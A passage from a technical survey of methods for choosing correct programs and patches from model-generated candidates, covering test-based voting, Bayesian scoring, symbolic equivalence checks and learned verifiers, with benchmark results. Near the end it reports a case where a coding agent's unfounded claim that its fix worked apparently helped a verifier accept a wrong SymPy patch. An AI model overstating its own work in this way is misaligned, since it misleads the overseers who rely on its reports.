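P(pass matrix | guess) × P(guess)

With N programs and M tests, there are 2^(N+M) possible guesses about which are correct. But all correct programs must pass the same tests, so they belong to the same consensus set, and the tests in that set must be the correct ones. B4 also assumes that the programs in a set are either all correct or all wrong, which leaves only one guess per consensus set.

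Nobody knows the four probabilities in advance, so B4 averages over a range of values for each, giving more weight to plausible ones. When the researchers measured the real values on HumanEval with five models, θ0 was mostly near zero, while θ1 was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. B4's weights reflect both findings. The result is a product of four Beta functions, which gives the method its name:

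B(n₁ + 1, m₁ − n₁ + 1) · B(n₀ + 1, m₀ − n₀ + β) · B(g + α, N − g + 1) · B(h + α, M − h + 1)

Here B(a, b) is the integral of t^(a−1)(1 − t)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. The set contains g programs and h tests. Programs outside the set pass the set's tests n₁ times in m₁ runs, and they pass the remaining tests n₀ times in m₀ runs. A high α favours large sets, much as CodeT does. A high β lowers a set's score if the other programs often pass tests that the set's programs fail.

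In the example, the correct pair has g = 2 and h = 3. The other two programs pass the pair's tests in 3 of 6 runs and the remaining tests in 3 of 4. With α and β both set to 10, the pair scores 1.20 × 10⁻¹², about ten times x3's score of 1.15 × 10⁻¹³. If x4 repeats x3's mistake, B4 also fails, because the wrong pair then scores about 16 times as much as the correct pair under the same settings.

The same framework shows that counting passed tests, one of the simpler rules, needs many correct tests to work well. As the number of correct tests grows, the chance that a wrong program passes as many tests as a correct one falls exponentially towards zero. With a fixed set of tests, however, the rule's accuracy falls towards zero as the number of wrong programs grows, because each one might pass enough tests by luck.

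CodeT benefits from more programs, but only if enough of them are correct. With a fixed set of tests, the outcome depends on each group's share of the programs multiplied by the number of tests the group passes. As the number of programs grows, CodeT's error rate falls towards zero if this product is higher for the correct group than for every wrong one, and rises towards 100% if a wrong group has the higher product. In the example, correct programs pass three tests and x3 passes four, so correct programs must be at least a third more common than programs with x3's mistake.

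Chen, Hong and colleagues tested B4 on tasks for which a model had written both correct and wrong programs. Depending on the settings, B4's accuracy was on average 6.1% to 7.5% higher than CodeT's in relative terms, and 10.1% to 12.0% higher on tasks where fewer than half of the programs were correct. The gain was largest on APPS competition problems of the latter kind, where a random pick scored 7.0%, CodeT 16.0% and the best version of B4 24.0%. The advantage was smaller and less reliable with a stronger generator. For DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, CodeT scored 79.2%, the three versions of B4 between 78.5% and 80.5%, and a simple vote by group size 80.4%.

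### Does a more exact calculation help?

B4 simplifies by treating all the programs in a set as correct or wrong together. In November 2026, Cai's *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* tested whether this changes which program is selected. The exact method adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which a given program is correct, including those in which other programs in its set are wrong.

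Under B4's three default settings, the exact method did not change the choice of programs in any of the 2,421 comparisons on pass matrices from earlier studies or the 4,035 on matrices from a separate project. Cai then tried 80 settings on the second collection, and the choice changed in only 85 of 107,600 comparisons. Four of these changes improved the result, five made it worse and 76 had no effect.

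More exact arithmetic adds almost nothing, so better choices would have to come from different evidence or assumptions. Cai also proves a limit on what can be inferred from the pass matrix, by constructing two situations that produce statistically identical matrices although a different group is correct in each. Any rule that does well in one must do badly in the other. B4's default settings treat one of the two as very unlikely, which helps only if that assumption is correct.

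The matrices also cast some doubt on B4's central assumption that correct programs always give the same results on the generated tests. In 156 of the 1,345 matrices from the separate project, two programs that passed all the available benchmark tests gave different results on the generated tests. Some of these programs may have been wrong, however, since each task had at most eight benchmark tests.

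### Partial agreement

CodeT can put programs that behave differently into the same group, because it records only whether they pass each test. On a HumanEval task about the area of a triangle, it grouped a program that rounds its answer to two decimal places with programs that do not round. SRank, the method by To and colleagues, groups programs by their actual outputs and also gives credit for partial agreement between groups. The score of group i is

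Rᵢ = Σⱼ Iᵢⱼ · Vⱼ

where Iᵢⱼ is the share of test inputs on which groups i and j give the same output, and Vⱼ reflects the size of group j and the share of tests it passes.

Suppose three groups of equal size return the following outputs on four inputs:

- Group 1: 10, 20, 30, 40
- Group 2: 11, 20, 30, 40
- Group 3: 10, 20, 30, 41

A vote that requires identical outputs ends in a tie. Group 1 shares three outputs with each of the other two groups, for a total of six. Groups 2 and 3 share only two with each other, so each has a total of five. SRank therefore chooses group 1. This helps when programs fail on different inputs, because even a faulty program then adds to the correct program's total for each input it gets right.

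With code-davinci-002, SRank scored 69.7% on HumanEval, compared with 65.8% for CodeT. Without the credit for partial agreement, SRank scored 66.1%, so nearly all of the gain came from that credit. Across six models, SRank beat CodeT on HumanEval by an average of 3.6 points. On the competition problems in APPS, SRank scored 3.3% and CodeT scored 2.2%.

### One formula for several methods

Li, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *DOCE*, treat voting on outputs as a case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method also used in machine translation. It chooses the candidate y′ that is most similar, on average, to all N candidates:

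maximise (1/N) Σ U(y, y′) over all candidates y

The function U measures how similar two programs are. If U is 1 when they give identical outputs on every input and 0 otherwise, the formula gives MBR-exec's vote. *Formalizing Test-Time Compute for Function-Level Code Generation* (Li, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) later extended this view to SRank and CodeT. For SRank, U is the share of inputs on which the outputs match. For CodeT, U is 1 if the two programs pass the same tests, and the average is then multiplied by the share of tests passed.

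The formula shows that this ranking depends on errors being independent. It treats each candidate as a possible version of the correct program, so a mistake that appears in 40% of the candidates gets 40% of the weight.

A common formula also makes the methods easier to compare under equal conditions. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved when CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote both the tests and 50 programs per task. "Examples" means that programs had to pass the examples in the task description.

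| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 30.2 | 41.9 | 13.3 |
| CodeT | 43.3 | 49.4 | 19.6 |
| SRank | 46.0 | 48.7 | 20.8 |
| Examples only | 59.7 | 60.8 | 29.6 |
| Examples and CodeT | 58.7 | 58.9 | 29.9 |
| Examples and SRank | 64.2 | 61.6 | 32.0 |
| At least one of 50 correct | 76.2 | 72.0 | 44.1 |

A few reliable examples were more useful than 100 or 200 generated tests. Among programs that passed the examples, CodeT gave no further improvement on average, while SRank still gained between one and five points. The original CodeT and SRank experiments removed the examples from the task descriptions, which made generated tests look more useful than they are when examples are available. However, the comparison somewhat favours the examples because they can also appear among the hidden tests. A stronger model would probably also have written better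 tests.

The choice of inputs also matters. In the DOCE experiments, voting on outputs solved 70.1% of HumanEval+ after programs that failed the examples were removed. That vote used the inputs of the hidden tests, which would not be available in practice.

### Searching for a difference instead of sampling tests

Generated tests can miss inputs on which two programs differ. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, search for such inputs with symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for unknown values and records the conditions under which the program takes each path. A solver, software that finds values to satisfy logical conditions, then looks for an input that makes two programs behave differently. For the two perfect-square programs, any perfect square is such an input.

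The method first discards programs that fail the examples in the task. It then compares each remaining program with one representative of each existing group, starting with the largest. If the solver finds no difference within a time limit, the program joins that group. If the program differs from every representative, it starts a new group. Finally, the method submits the representative of the largest group.

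In one LiveCodeBench task, the input is a list of 1 to 13 integers between −9 and 9, and the program must find the largest product of any selection of them. Ten candidate programs passed the examples. The solver found that for the list `[0, 0, -1]`, one program returned 0 and another returned 1. The search divided the candidates into four groups, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct.

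With ten candidates from each of seven models, the symbolic method raised average accuracy from 75.4% to 82.6% on HumanEval+ and from 56.5% to 64.7% on LiveCodeBench. CodeT reached 79.3% and 61.1%, and SRank 79.8% and 61.3%. But the symbolic method checked the examples first, and Cho and colleagues describe no such step for CodeT or SRank. Without that step, the symbolic method scored 78.1% and 60.7%, slightly below both, so its lead may come entirely from checking the examples.

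More accurate comparisons made little difference to the final choice. Telling the solver which inputs the task allows raised the share of pairs it judged correctly on LiveCodeBench from 72.1% to 86.6%, but raised the share of tasks solved only from 64.6% to 64.7%. Even a perfect comparison would not remove shared mistakes, because programs with the same mistake would still be grouped together. Checking the examples reduced this problem, cutting the number of cases in which wrong programs dominated the largest group from 151 to 78 on LiveCodeBench and from 64 to 35 on HumanEval+.

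The symbolic method needs no further output from the language model. It took an average of 21 minutes to run on all of HumanEval+ using an ordinary processor, while generating CodeT's tests took about three hours on an H100, a costly graphics processor. Two unusually slow models account for most of the three hours, and for three of the seven models, generating the tests was faster than the symbolic search. The current version of the symbolic method works only for Python functions with clearly defined inputs, which limited the LiveCodeBench experiment to 438 of 1,055 problems.

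## Training a model to verify code

Choosing the largest group of programs with matching outputs goes wrong when many candidates share a mistake. A learned verifier such as CodeRanker can still help because it was trained on other programs, which researchers labelled using reliable tests. It then judges new programs for which no such tests exist.

Learned verifiers for self-contained programs produce one of three outputs:

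- a score, usually an estimate of the probability that the program is correct
- a reasoned verdict, for which the model writes out an analysis before it answers
- a test, which a computer then runs on the candidates

The faulty perfect-square program returns 36 for the input 36, when it should return 49. A verifier that outputs a score might give it 0.4. A verifier that reasons before giving a verdict would trace the loop until it stops at 6 and conclude that the program is wrong. A verifier that writes tests would supply the input 36, perhaps with the expected output 49.

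### Outcomes and steps

An outcome verifier is trained only on final results, such as whether the whole program passed its tests. A process verifier scores each step, so it can locate the error in a solution. The steps are lines of reasoning in mathematics, but in code a step could be a line of the program, a line of a model's written analysis or a step in the program's execution. Execution steps are the easiest to label, because a computer can record every variable as the program runs. For the faulty perfect-square program, the record would show that `i` stops at 6 when it should have reached 7.

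*ExecVerify* (2026) uses such records for training. It first rewards a model for correctly answering questions about which path a program takes and what values its variables hold along the way. A later stage rewards the model for writing code that passes unit tests. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as 32-billion-parameter models on tests of execution reasoning and also became better at writing code. Step-by-step rewards can therefore teach a model to follow a program, a skill a verifier needs. However, ExecVerify trains models to write code, and its results do not show how well such a model would choose among candidates. The verifiers described below all learn from outcomes.

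### Reading a program together with its output

Ni, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *LEVER*, ran each program first and gave the verifier the result. The method has four steps:

1. A code model writes 50 or 100 programs for the task, and the software removes duplicates.
2. A computer runs each program and records its result, which may be a table, a number or an error message.
3. The verifier reads the task, the program and the result, and estimates the probability that the program is correct.
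4. LEVER multiplies this estimate by the generator's own probability for the program. It then adds up the products of all programs that gave the same result and submits a program from the group with the highest total.

In symbols, the score of program y for task x is

R(y) = Σ P(y′|x) · P(correct | x, y′, result of y′)

where the sum covers every program y′ that has the same result as y.

Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a question to a database: how many students in the class are between 20 and 30 years old?

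| Query | Result | Generator's probability | Verifier's estimate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the names | John, ... | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Count the names | 5 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Count the rows | 5 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Use a column that does not exist | Error | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The generator's most probable query lists the students, but the question asks how many there are. The two queries that return 5 have a combined score of 0.35, so LEVER submits one of them.

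In the main experiments, code-davinci-002 wrote the programs, and the verifiers were older language models about 0.5% of its size. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Tasks | One attempt | Most probable program that runs | LEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (database queries) | 75.3 | 77.3 | 81.9 |
| WikiTableQuestions (questions about tables) | 53.0 | 54.9 | 65.8 |
| GSM8k (word problems, solved in Python) | 67.2 | 72.6 | 84.5 |
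| MBPP | 62.0 | 60.2 | 68.9 |

The researchers measured the Spider results on the same tasks they used to choose the verifier, so these results may overstate the gain. For MBPP, they report results on both those tasks and separate test tasks. The gain over a single attempt was 14.3 points on the tasks used to choose the verifier and 6.9 points on the test tasks.

When Ni and colleagues hid the execution results from the verifier, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on WikiTableQuestions and 5.6 on MBPP, but by only 3.0 on Spider and 1.2 on GSM8k. Execution results helped most where many programs crashed, and also helped when an answer had the wrong type or an implausible size. LEVER's most common failure was that no candidate was correct. The next most common was that a wrong program's result had the same type and range as the correct result, as with the perfect-square programs, where 36 and 49 are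 both plausible answers.

On three of the four datasets, the estimates from LEVER's verifier helped identify obvious mistakes but were unreliable for comparing the programs it rated highest. The generator's probabilities were more useful for those programs, and combining the two worked best on all four datasets. To verify functions, LEVER still needs inputs to run them on, which a real task may not supply.

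### Keeping test results away from the judge

In *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (August 2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues objected to giving execution results to the model that judges a program, because their own judge came to rely on those results too heavily. It tended to approve hardware designs that passed their generated tests, despite faults the tests had missed, and to reject designs that failed, even when the tests were at fault.

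Their alternative, EAHC, gathers the two kinds of evidence separately. One process writes tests from the task description, without access to the candidates. In the other, a 4-billion-parameter judge reads the task and a candidate, without access to test results, and votes three times on whether the candidate is correct. EAHC then groups the candidates that pass and fail the same tests and scores each group:

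score = 0.6 × share of tests passed + 0.4 × highest judge score in the group

EAHC submits the candidate that the judge rated best in the highest-scoring group. Grouping also evens out the judge's inconsistency. Among pairs of candidates that passed all the hidden tests, the judge scored the two candidates differently in 15% of cases on one benchmark and 27% on the other, sometimes even when their texts were identical.

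Across nine generators with ten candidates each, the results were as follows.

| Method | VerilogEval-v2 | ResBench |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 54.0 | 53.2 |
| Generated tests alone | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Judge alone | 62.8 | 63.1 |
| Judge that receives test results | 60.6 | 63.7 |
| EAHC | 65.1 | 68.3 |
| At least one of ten correct | 71.3 | 77.8 |

EAHC beat the version in which the judge receives test results for every generator on both benchmarks. Yang, Hu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. Suppose a judge reaches a verdict R and then revises it to R′ after receiving the test results E. If Y stands for whether the program is correct, then

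I(Y; R′ | E) ≤ I(Y; R | E)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The revised verdict cannot add more to the test results than the original verdict did. This applies only to a judge that revises a finished verdict, however, and not to one that rereads the program with the results in hand.

The experiment does not refute LEVER either. Yang, Hu and colleagues changed only the prompt of a judge trained without test results, whereas LEVER's verifier was trained with them. LEVER's verifier also receives what a program returned, while EAHC's judge would receive pass or fail verdicts from generated tests that rejected nearly half of the correct designs.

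### Learning from high-scoring mistakes

*Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking* (Sorokin, Sedykh and Malykh, 2025) focuses on wrong programs with high scores, as Top Pass does, but uses them in a training loop. Its model, RewardRanker, scores programs by reading them, without running them. It first trains on 2 million examples, each with a task, a correct program and a wrong one, and learns to score the correct program higher.

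The next step is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The generator gets a reward for programs that RewardRanker scores highly. The researchers then run the generator's new programs on tests, add those that failed despite high scores to the training data, and train RewardRanker again.

The full loop improved results only slightly. On HumanEval problems translated into eight programming languages, a 6.7-billion-parameter generator solved 66.1% on average. Choosing among ten candidates with RewardRanker raised this to 69.9%, slightly above the 69.2% of a 33-billion-parameter generator. After a second round, the version with self-training examples scored 70.9%, and another version trained with high-scoring mistakes scored 69.7%. On MBPP, RewardRanker reached 69.9% without running any programs, compared with 69.4%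 for a reproduction of LEVER with models of the same size.

### Verdicts with reasoning

Reinforcement learning can train a verifier without written analyses to copy, which are scarce. The model writes an analysis of the candidates and selects one as correct. The reward is 1 if the selection is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each question, the software samples 16 responses from the model, compares each reward with the group's average, and makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely.

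Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, tested which parts of this expensive procedure matter. They collected programs that language models had written for 4,903 contest problems and ran them on tests. From these they built lists of two to five programs, each with exactly one that passed every test. A random pick would be right about 32% of the time. All the training lists were easy: weaker models had written the programs, and the wrong ones passed at most half of the tests. The researchers then used four sets of new problems to evaluate the verifiers:

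- lists like those in training
- lists of programs by stronger models
- hard lists, in which the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests
- lists with misleading edits that made wrong programs look better and correct ones look worse

The experiments removed one ingredient of the training at a time: on-policy data, negative examples or thinking traces. On-policy data consists of responses that the current version of the model has just written. Without it, the model trained on a fixed set of good and bad responses collected in advance. Without negative examples, which are wrong responses, the model learned only from its successes. Thinking traces are long passages of reasoning, here up to 16,384 tokens. Models without them wrote ordinary explanations of up to 4,096 tokens.

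The table gives the average accuracy on the four sets, in per cent, for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| Fixed data | 21.1 | 55.9 | 73.9 |
| No negative examples | 32.3 | 52.7 | 67.2 |
| No thinking traces | 35.4 | 50.1 | 54.3 |

The smallest model depended most on on-policy data. Before training, it answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so it was unlikely to produce the good responses that training on a fixed data set would teach it to prefer. For the largest model, using fixed data lowered accuracy by less than 7 points and cut the cost of each training step from $37 to $7. Removing negative examples lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points at every model size. Without them, the largest model also became less accurate as training went on.

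Thinking traces helped the largest model most, though much of their benefit came from their length. With the same limit of 4,096 tokens, they improved the 14-billion-parameter model by 8 points, from 54.3% to 62.7%, and the two smaller models by only 1 to 2 points. Raising the limit to 16,384 tokens improved the 14-billion-parameter model by another 18 points.

Programs by stronger models were not much harder to judge than those by weaker ones. The largest model scored 88.0% on lists like those in training, 83.7% on programs by stronger models and 66.8% on the hard lists. Training on fixed data gave 67.6% on the hard lists and training without negative examples gave 65.2%, so neither change made much difference to how well the model told a correct program from a nearly correct one. Longer reasoning did help, since the model without thinking traces scored 44.2%.

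### Why random inputs miss faults

When a verifier produces a test, a computer judges the code by running it, so the test's usefulness depends on the choice of input. Random inputs are easy to generate but often fail to expose a fault. Between 1 and 10,000, the two perfect-square programs return different results only for the 100 perfect squares, so 64 random inputs have a 47% chance of exposing the fault. If the range extends to a million, the chance drops to 6%.

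Adding more inputs helps less than one might expect, because random inputs tend to resemble each other and so catch the same faults. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, estimate that n tests are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between the tests' successes. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of exposing a fault and ρ is 0.05. A hundred tests would then find the fault about 83% of the time, and an unlimited number about 88%. A hundred independent tests would almost never miss it. The formula is an approximation, but the researchers did find that detection levelled off below 100% on 1,840 contest problems, for which they had collected an average of 37 wrong human solutions each.

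### Training a model to write tests

CodeT uses a general code model to write its tests. CodeRM, from *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025), uses an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to write tests, with both inputs and expected outputs. It selects the candidate that passes the most tests. CodeRM can also predict how often the generator will succeed on each task and divide a fixed testing budget among the tasks accordingly.

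Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained a much smaller test writer, with 0.6 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. During training, the model writes tests for a program known to be correct, and a computer runs them. Apart from a point for the right format, the reward depends on what happens:

- If the test crashes, the reward is −2.
- If the test expects the wrong output, the reward lies between −2 and −1, with a milder penalty for more complex programs.
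- If the program passes, the reward is (1 + D) · (e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1).

Here c is branch coverage, the share of the program's branches (the possible paths at each decision) that the test exercises. D measures the program's complexity from 0 to 1, and α is a constant that makes the last branches covered add more to the reward than the first. With α = 3 and a simple program (D = 0), covering half the branches gives a reward of 0.18, and covering the rest adds 0.82. This encourages the model to test unusual cases as well as obvious ones.

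CVeDRL's tests were valid far more often than CodeRM's. On HumanEval+, the correct program passed 86% of CVeDRL's tests and 33% of CodeRM's. Test length probably explains part of the difference, because one wrong check can make a whole test fail. CodeRM's tests contained about seven checks each, while CVeDRL's contained between two and three.

Better tests improved the choice of programs very little. With GPT-4o-mini's programs on HumanEval+, choosing at random scored 82.6%, choosing with CodeRM's tests 86.5% and choosing with CVeDRL's tests 87.1%. CVeDRL beat CodeRM in all 12 combinations of generator and benchmark, but by an average of only 0.6 points. Its practical advantage is speed, with average latency falling from 1.78 to 0.66 seconds. The paper's claim that inference is more than 20 times faster refers to tokens per second relative to the number of parameters.

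The gain may be small partly because the reward never involves a wrong program. For example, a test with input 6 and expected output 9 is correct, and it covers every branch of the correct perfect-square program because the program enters and leaves its loop. This test would earn the full reward for coverage, but the faulty program also passes it.

### Searching for an input that separates two programs

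In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a verifier directly for telling programs apart. The verifier receives a contest problem and two candidate programs. It can run code, inspect the results and revise its approach over several turns before writing a short program that generates an input. The reward is 1 if the two candidates return different outputs for that input, 0 if they agree and −1 if the input breaks the rules of the problem.

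The verifier first learned from about 60,000 successful attempts by a larger model. Reinforcement learning then concentrated on pairs of programs whose outputs differ on few inputs. To choose among candidate programs, the software repeatedly picks two at random and asks the verifier for an input on which their outputs differ. It then runs all the candidates on all these inputs. For each input, the candidates that produced the most common output each get a vote, and the candidate with the most votes overall is selected. The verifier therefore never has to supply a correct output.

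One of its inputs exposed a fault that a benchmark's own tests had missed. The problem is to remove neighbouring pairs of numbers from a list repeatedly. Each removal scores the difference between the two numbers, and the goal is the highest total. The verifier produced the list

`[98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96]`

for which one program returned 159 and another 167. Both had passed all of the benchmark's tests.

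One can check the answer by hand. Removing 98 and 77 scores 21. Removing 86 and 25 then scores 61 and leaves 2 and 79 side by side, which score 77 more. The total is 159, with 96 left over. No other order scores higher. The numbers on each side of the leftover number have to pair up among themselves, so each side must have an even count, and the leftover number can only be 98, 2, 25 or 96. The totals in these cases cannot exceed 157, 99, 122 and 159 respectively. The program that returned 167 had paired numbers that can never become neighbours.

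The paper reports gains of up to 10 to 15 points in Best@k, but the baseline is a random pick. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when Qwen3-235B, a large open model, wrote 64 candidate programs per problem. In the row for generated tests, an untrained Qwen model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, and CodeRM's voting method was used to choose the program.

| Method | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | CodeForces |
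|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 75.4 | 74.7 | 37.1 | 23.6 | 39.7 |
| General reward model | 73.6 | 74.9 | 34.9 | 22.0 | 34.4 |
| Generated tests | 77.5 | 80.3 | 39.5 | 27.1 | 45.1 |
| Random inputs | 82.2 | 78.9 | 44.2 | 29.7 | 45.4 |
| Agentic verifier | 84.1 | 82.9 | 48.6 | 31.2 | 50.9 |

The agentic verifier beat the best other method by 0.1 to 4.4 points across the two generators in the study. Training accounts for much of that lead. With 64 inputs per problem, the trained verifier solved 47.3% of OJBench, compared with 43.3% for an untrained model of similar size and 43.2% for an untrained model more than seven times as large.

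Every method that ran programs could use up to 512 inputs or tests per problem, but the methods did not use equal amounts of computation. The agentic verifier needs a separate session of reasoning and running code for each input, while a short script can produce random inputs with very little computation. The final vote can also still select a wrong program when most candidates share the same mistake.

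### Is verifying easier than generating?

The case for verifiers rests largely on the premise that judging a program is easier than writing one. Many problems are easier to check than to solve. Filling in a Sudoku grid, for example, can take an hour, while checking a finished one takes a minute. This is only partly true of programs. One wrong output proves that a program is incorrect, but a correct program must work on every allowed input, and getting the right outputs on some of them doesn't prove that it will.

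Finding a fault can be much easier than writing a correct program. For the list of seven numbers, there are only 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 ways to remove the pairs, so a simple program can try them all, though this would take far too long on the long lists that contest programs usually handle. LEVER's training results also suggest that checking is easier. A small verifier trained on 500 examples from Spider chose among the programs of an untuned generator, and it scored about 7 points higher than a larger model trained to write the queries from the same examples.

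The premise fails when the verifier must supply the correct output of a difficult problem, because that can require solving the problem. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) found that only 35% to 51% of the tests that a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote for BigCodeBench were valid. For a much larger Qwen model on simpler Python problems, 54% to 73% were valid. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, models wrote 50 tests for each contest problem, and the tests exposed all the known wrong solutions for only about one problem in ten. The agentic verifier avoids this difficulty by leaving the outputs to the candidates, but it then has to rely on their vote.

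Verification also becomes harder as candidates improve, because the remaining wrong programs are often nearly right, like those on Aletheia's hard lists. On VerilogEval-v2, EAHC raised the average score of its nine generators by 11 points, but GPT-5's score fell from 85.9% with a single attempt at the most predictable setting to 84.0% when EAHC chose among ten more varied attempts.

Unclear tasks can mislead a learned verifier, just as they can lead CodeT to a wrong program. On VerilogEval-v2 tasks with both correct and wrong candidates, EAHC's tests and its judge both favoured a wrong candidate in 16.1% of cases, compared with the 9.4% expected if their errors were independent. Circuits that store a state were the worst affected. Their descriptions often leave out details such as whether a high or a low signal resets the circuit, and a verifier that guesses wrong will approve designs based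 on the same guess.

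## Verifying changes to a whole code base

A self-contained program fits on a page and runs in about a second. A patch may also be short, but whether it works depends on the project around it. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average SWE-bench task involves a project with nearly 3,000 files and 364,000 lines of code, not counting tests, and that the average human fix edits 33 lines.

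Running a whole code base takes preparation because each version of it needs particular versions of other software. Pan and colleagues spent about 200 person-hours setting up 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects. The container images for these tasks, which package a project with everything it needs to run, take up 6 terabytes.

Even then, the right tests may not exist. A project's existing tests, called regression tests, check that old features still work, but often don't cover the behaviour requested in the issue. In their survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025) note that a test exposing the reported bug may not exist. Developers often don't write one afterwards either. In *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that only 28% of the small fixes they examined, from Python projects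 with at least 500 GitHub stars, included changes to the tests.

An agent provides more evidence than a finished program alone, because its trajectory, often tens of thousands of tokens long, includes the output of the commands it ran. Designers of a verifier have to decide whether it runs the code or only reads it, and whether it receives the patch alone or the whole trajectory. They also have to choose between training one verifier for all issues and having an agent build a new one for each issue, for example by writing tests.

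### Reading the trajectory

The verifier in SWE-Gym reads the issue, the trajectory and the patch, and answers YES or NO to whether the agent has solved the problem. Its score is

r = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

where l_yes and l_no are the log-probabilities of the two answers. If the model gives YES a probability of 60% and NO 20%, the score is 0.75.

Pan and colleagues trained this verifier, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 2,636 trajectories, half of them successful. On SWE-bench Verified, their agent solved 20.6% of the issues with one attempt and 32.0% when the verifier chose among 16 attempts. At least one of the 16 attempts succeeded for 42.8% of the issues, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible gain. With eight attempts, a verifier trained on a mixture of the agent's own trajectories and others by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 27%, while one trained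 only on the other models' trajectories levelled off at about 22%.

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured how much the trajectory helps a verifier. They trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter verifier on different inputs and had each version choose among 26 attempts per issue. The agent's thoughts are the comments it writes between actions.

| Input | Correct verdicts (%) | Best@26 (%) |
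|---|---|---|
| Patch and trajectory | 71.8 | 42.8 |
| Trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.8 | 41.4 |
| Patch only | 68.0 | 37.6 |

The trajectory raised Best@26 by about five points. Removing the agent's thoughts lowered the score by only 1.4 points, so most of the benefit probably came from the agent's actions and their results, such as test output. For single verdicts, however, the thoughts accounted for most of the difference.

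An agent's thoughts can also mislead the verifier. In one case, the verifier accepted a wrong patch for SymPy, a mathematics library. The agent's claim that the fix worked was among the passages that received the most attention (the weight a model gives to each earlier token). That doesn't prove the claim decided the verdict, but an agent's unfounded confidence could plausibly raise the score of a bad patch.

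Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, kept the YES-or-NO format and studied how to train such a verifier well. Their model has 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion for each token. They varied several choices:

- Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories sometimes did worse as the number of candidates grew, because one wrong patch with a very high score is enough to spoil a choice. Results improved up to about 25,000 trajectories and very little between there and 100,000.
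- Two successful trajectories for every failed one worked best overall. For the stronger of two generators, however, one success for every four failures gave slightly better choices, solving 71.8% of the issues instead of 71.0%.
- With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the verifier could score only 12.5% of the trajectories and solved 67.4%, barely more than a single attempt. A limit of 128,000 tokens covered 99.5% of them and raised the result to 73.0%. Doubling the limit again gave 74.4%.
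- Mixing the generator's own trajectories with others by Claude Sonnet 4 helped the verifier separate successes from failures. It raised the share of issues solved by about a point for the weaker generator and lowered it by less than a point for the stronger one.
- Of three collections of training tasks, SWE-rebench, which covers by far the most projects, gave the best choices. The final mixture consists mainly of SWE-rebench, with some tasks from the other two.

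The table compares the finished SWE-RM with earlier verifiers on SWE-bench Verified, where they choose among 32 attempts by two versions of Qwen3-Coder. Agentless writes tests to reproduce each issue. DeepSWE here is an agent, not the benchmark of that name, and has one verifier of each kind.

| Verifier | Method | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | | 51.6 | 67.0 |
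| Agentless | Runs tests | 52.6 | 65.0 |
| SWE-Gym | Reads | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepSWE | Runs tests | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| DeepSWE | Reads | 53.2 | 66.2 |
| SWE-RM | Reads | 62.0 | 74.6 |

SWE-Gym's verifier had raised its own agent's score by 11 points, but it made both of these agents slightly worse. It was trained on trajectories by older models, none longer than 32,000 tokens. SWE-RM had an advantage because its training included trajectories by Qwen3-Coder.

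### Comparing patches with each other

Xu and colleagues argue that reading trajectories ties a verifier to one agent's way of working. Their verifier, R4P, therefore reads only the issue and a group of four patches. It reasons in writing and then lists the patches it considers correct. In training, its reward is the share of the four patches that it classifies correctly. The 7,599 training groups came from patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for SWE-Gym tasks. These patches were labelled by running real tests, but R4P needs no tests once it is trained.

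R4P correctly judged 72.2% of 1,340 patches written by four other agents. About half of the patches were correct. GPT-5 reached 76.2% when given the same groups of patches. Before this training, the Qwen model underlying R4P scored 61.9% when it judged patches in groups and 55.9% when it judged them one at a time. Models that judge a patch alone tend to approve too many wrong ones. A second patch can expose a subtle fault. For example, if one patch contains `dict.value` and another contains `dict.get(value, None)`, the difference points to a lookup that will fail on an ordinary Python dictionary. A second patch can also supply missing context by editing a different part of the project. R4P's accuracy approached 90% when the patches in a group were either very similar or very different, and tended to be lower for patches with few edited lines.

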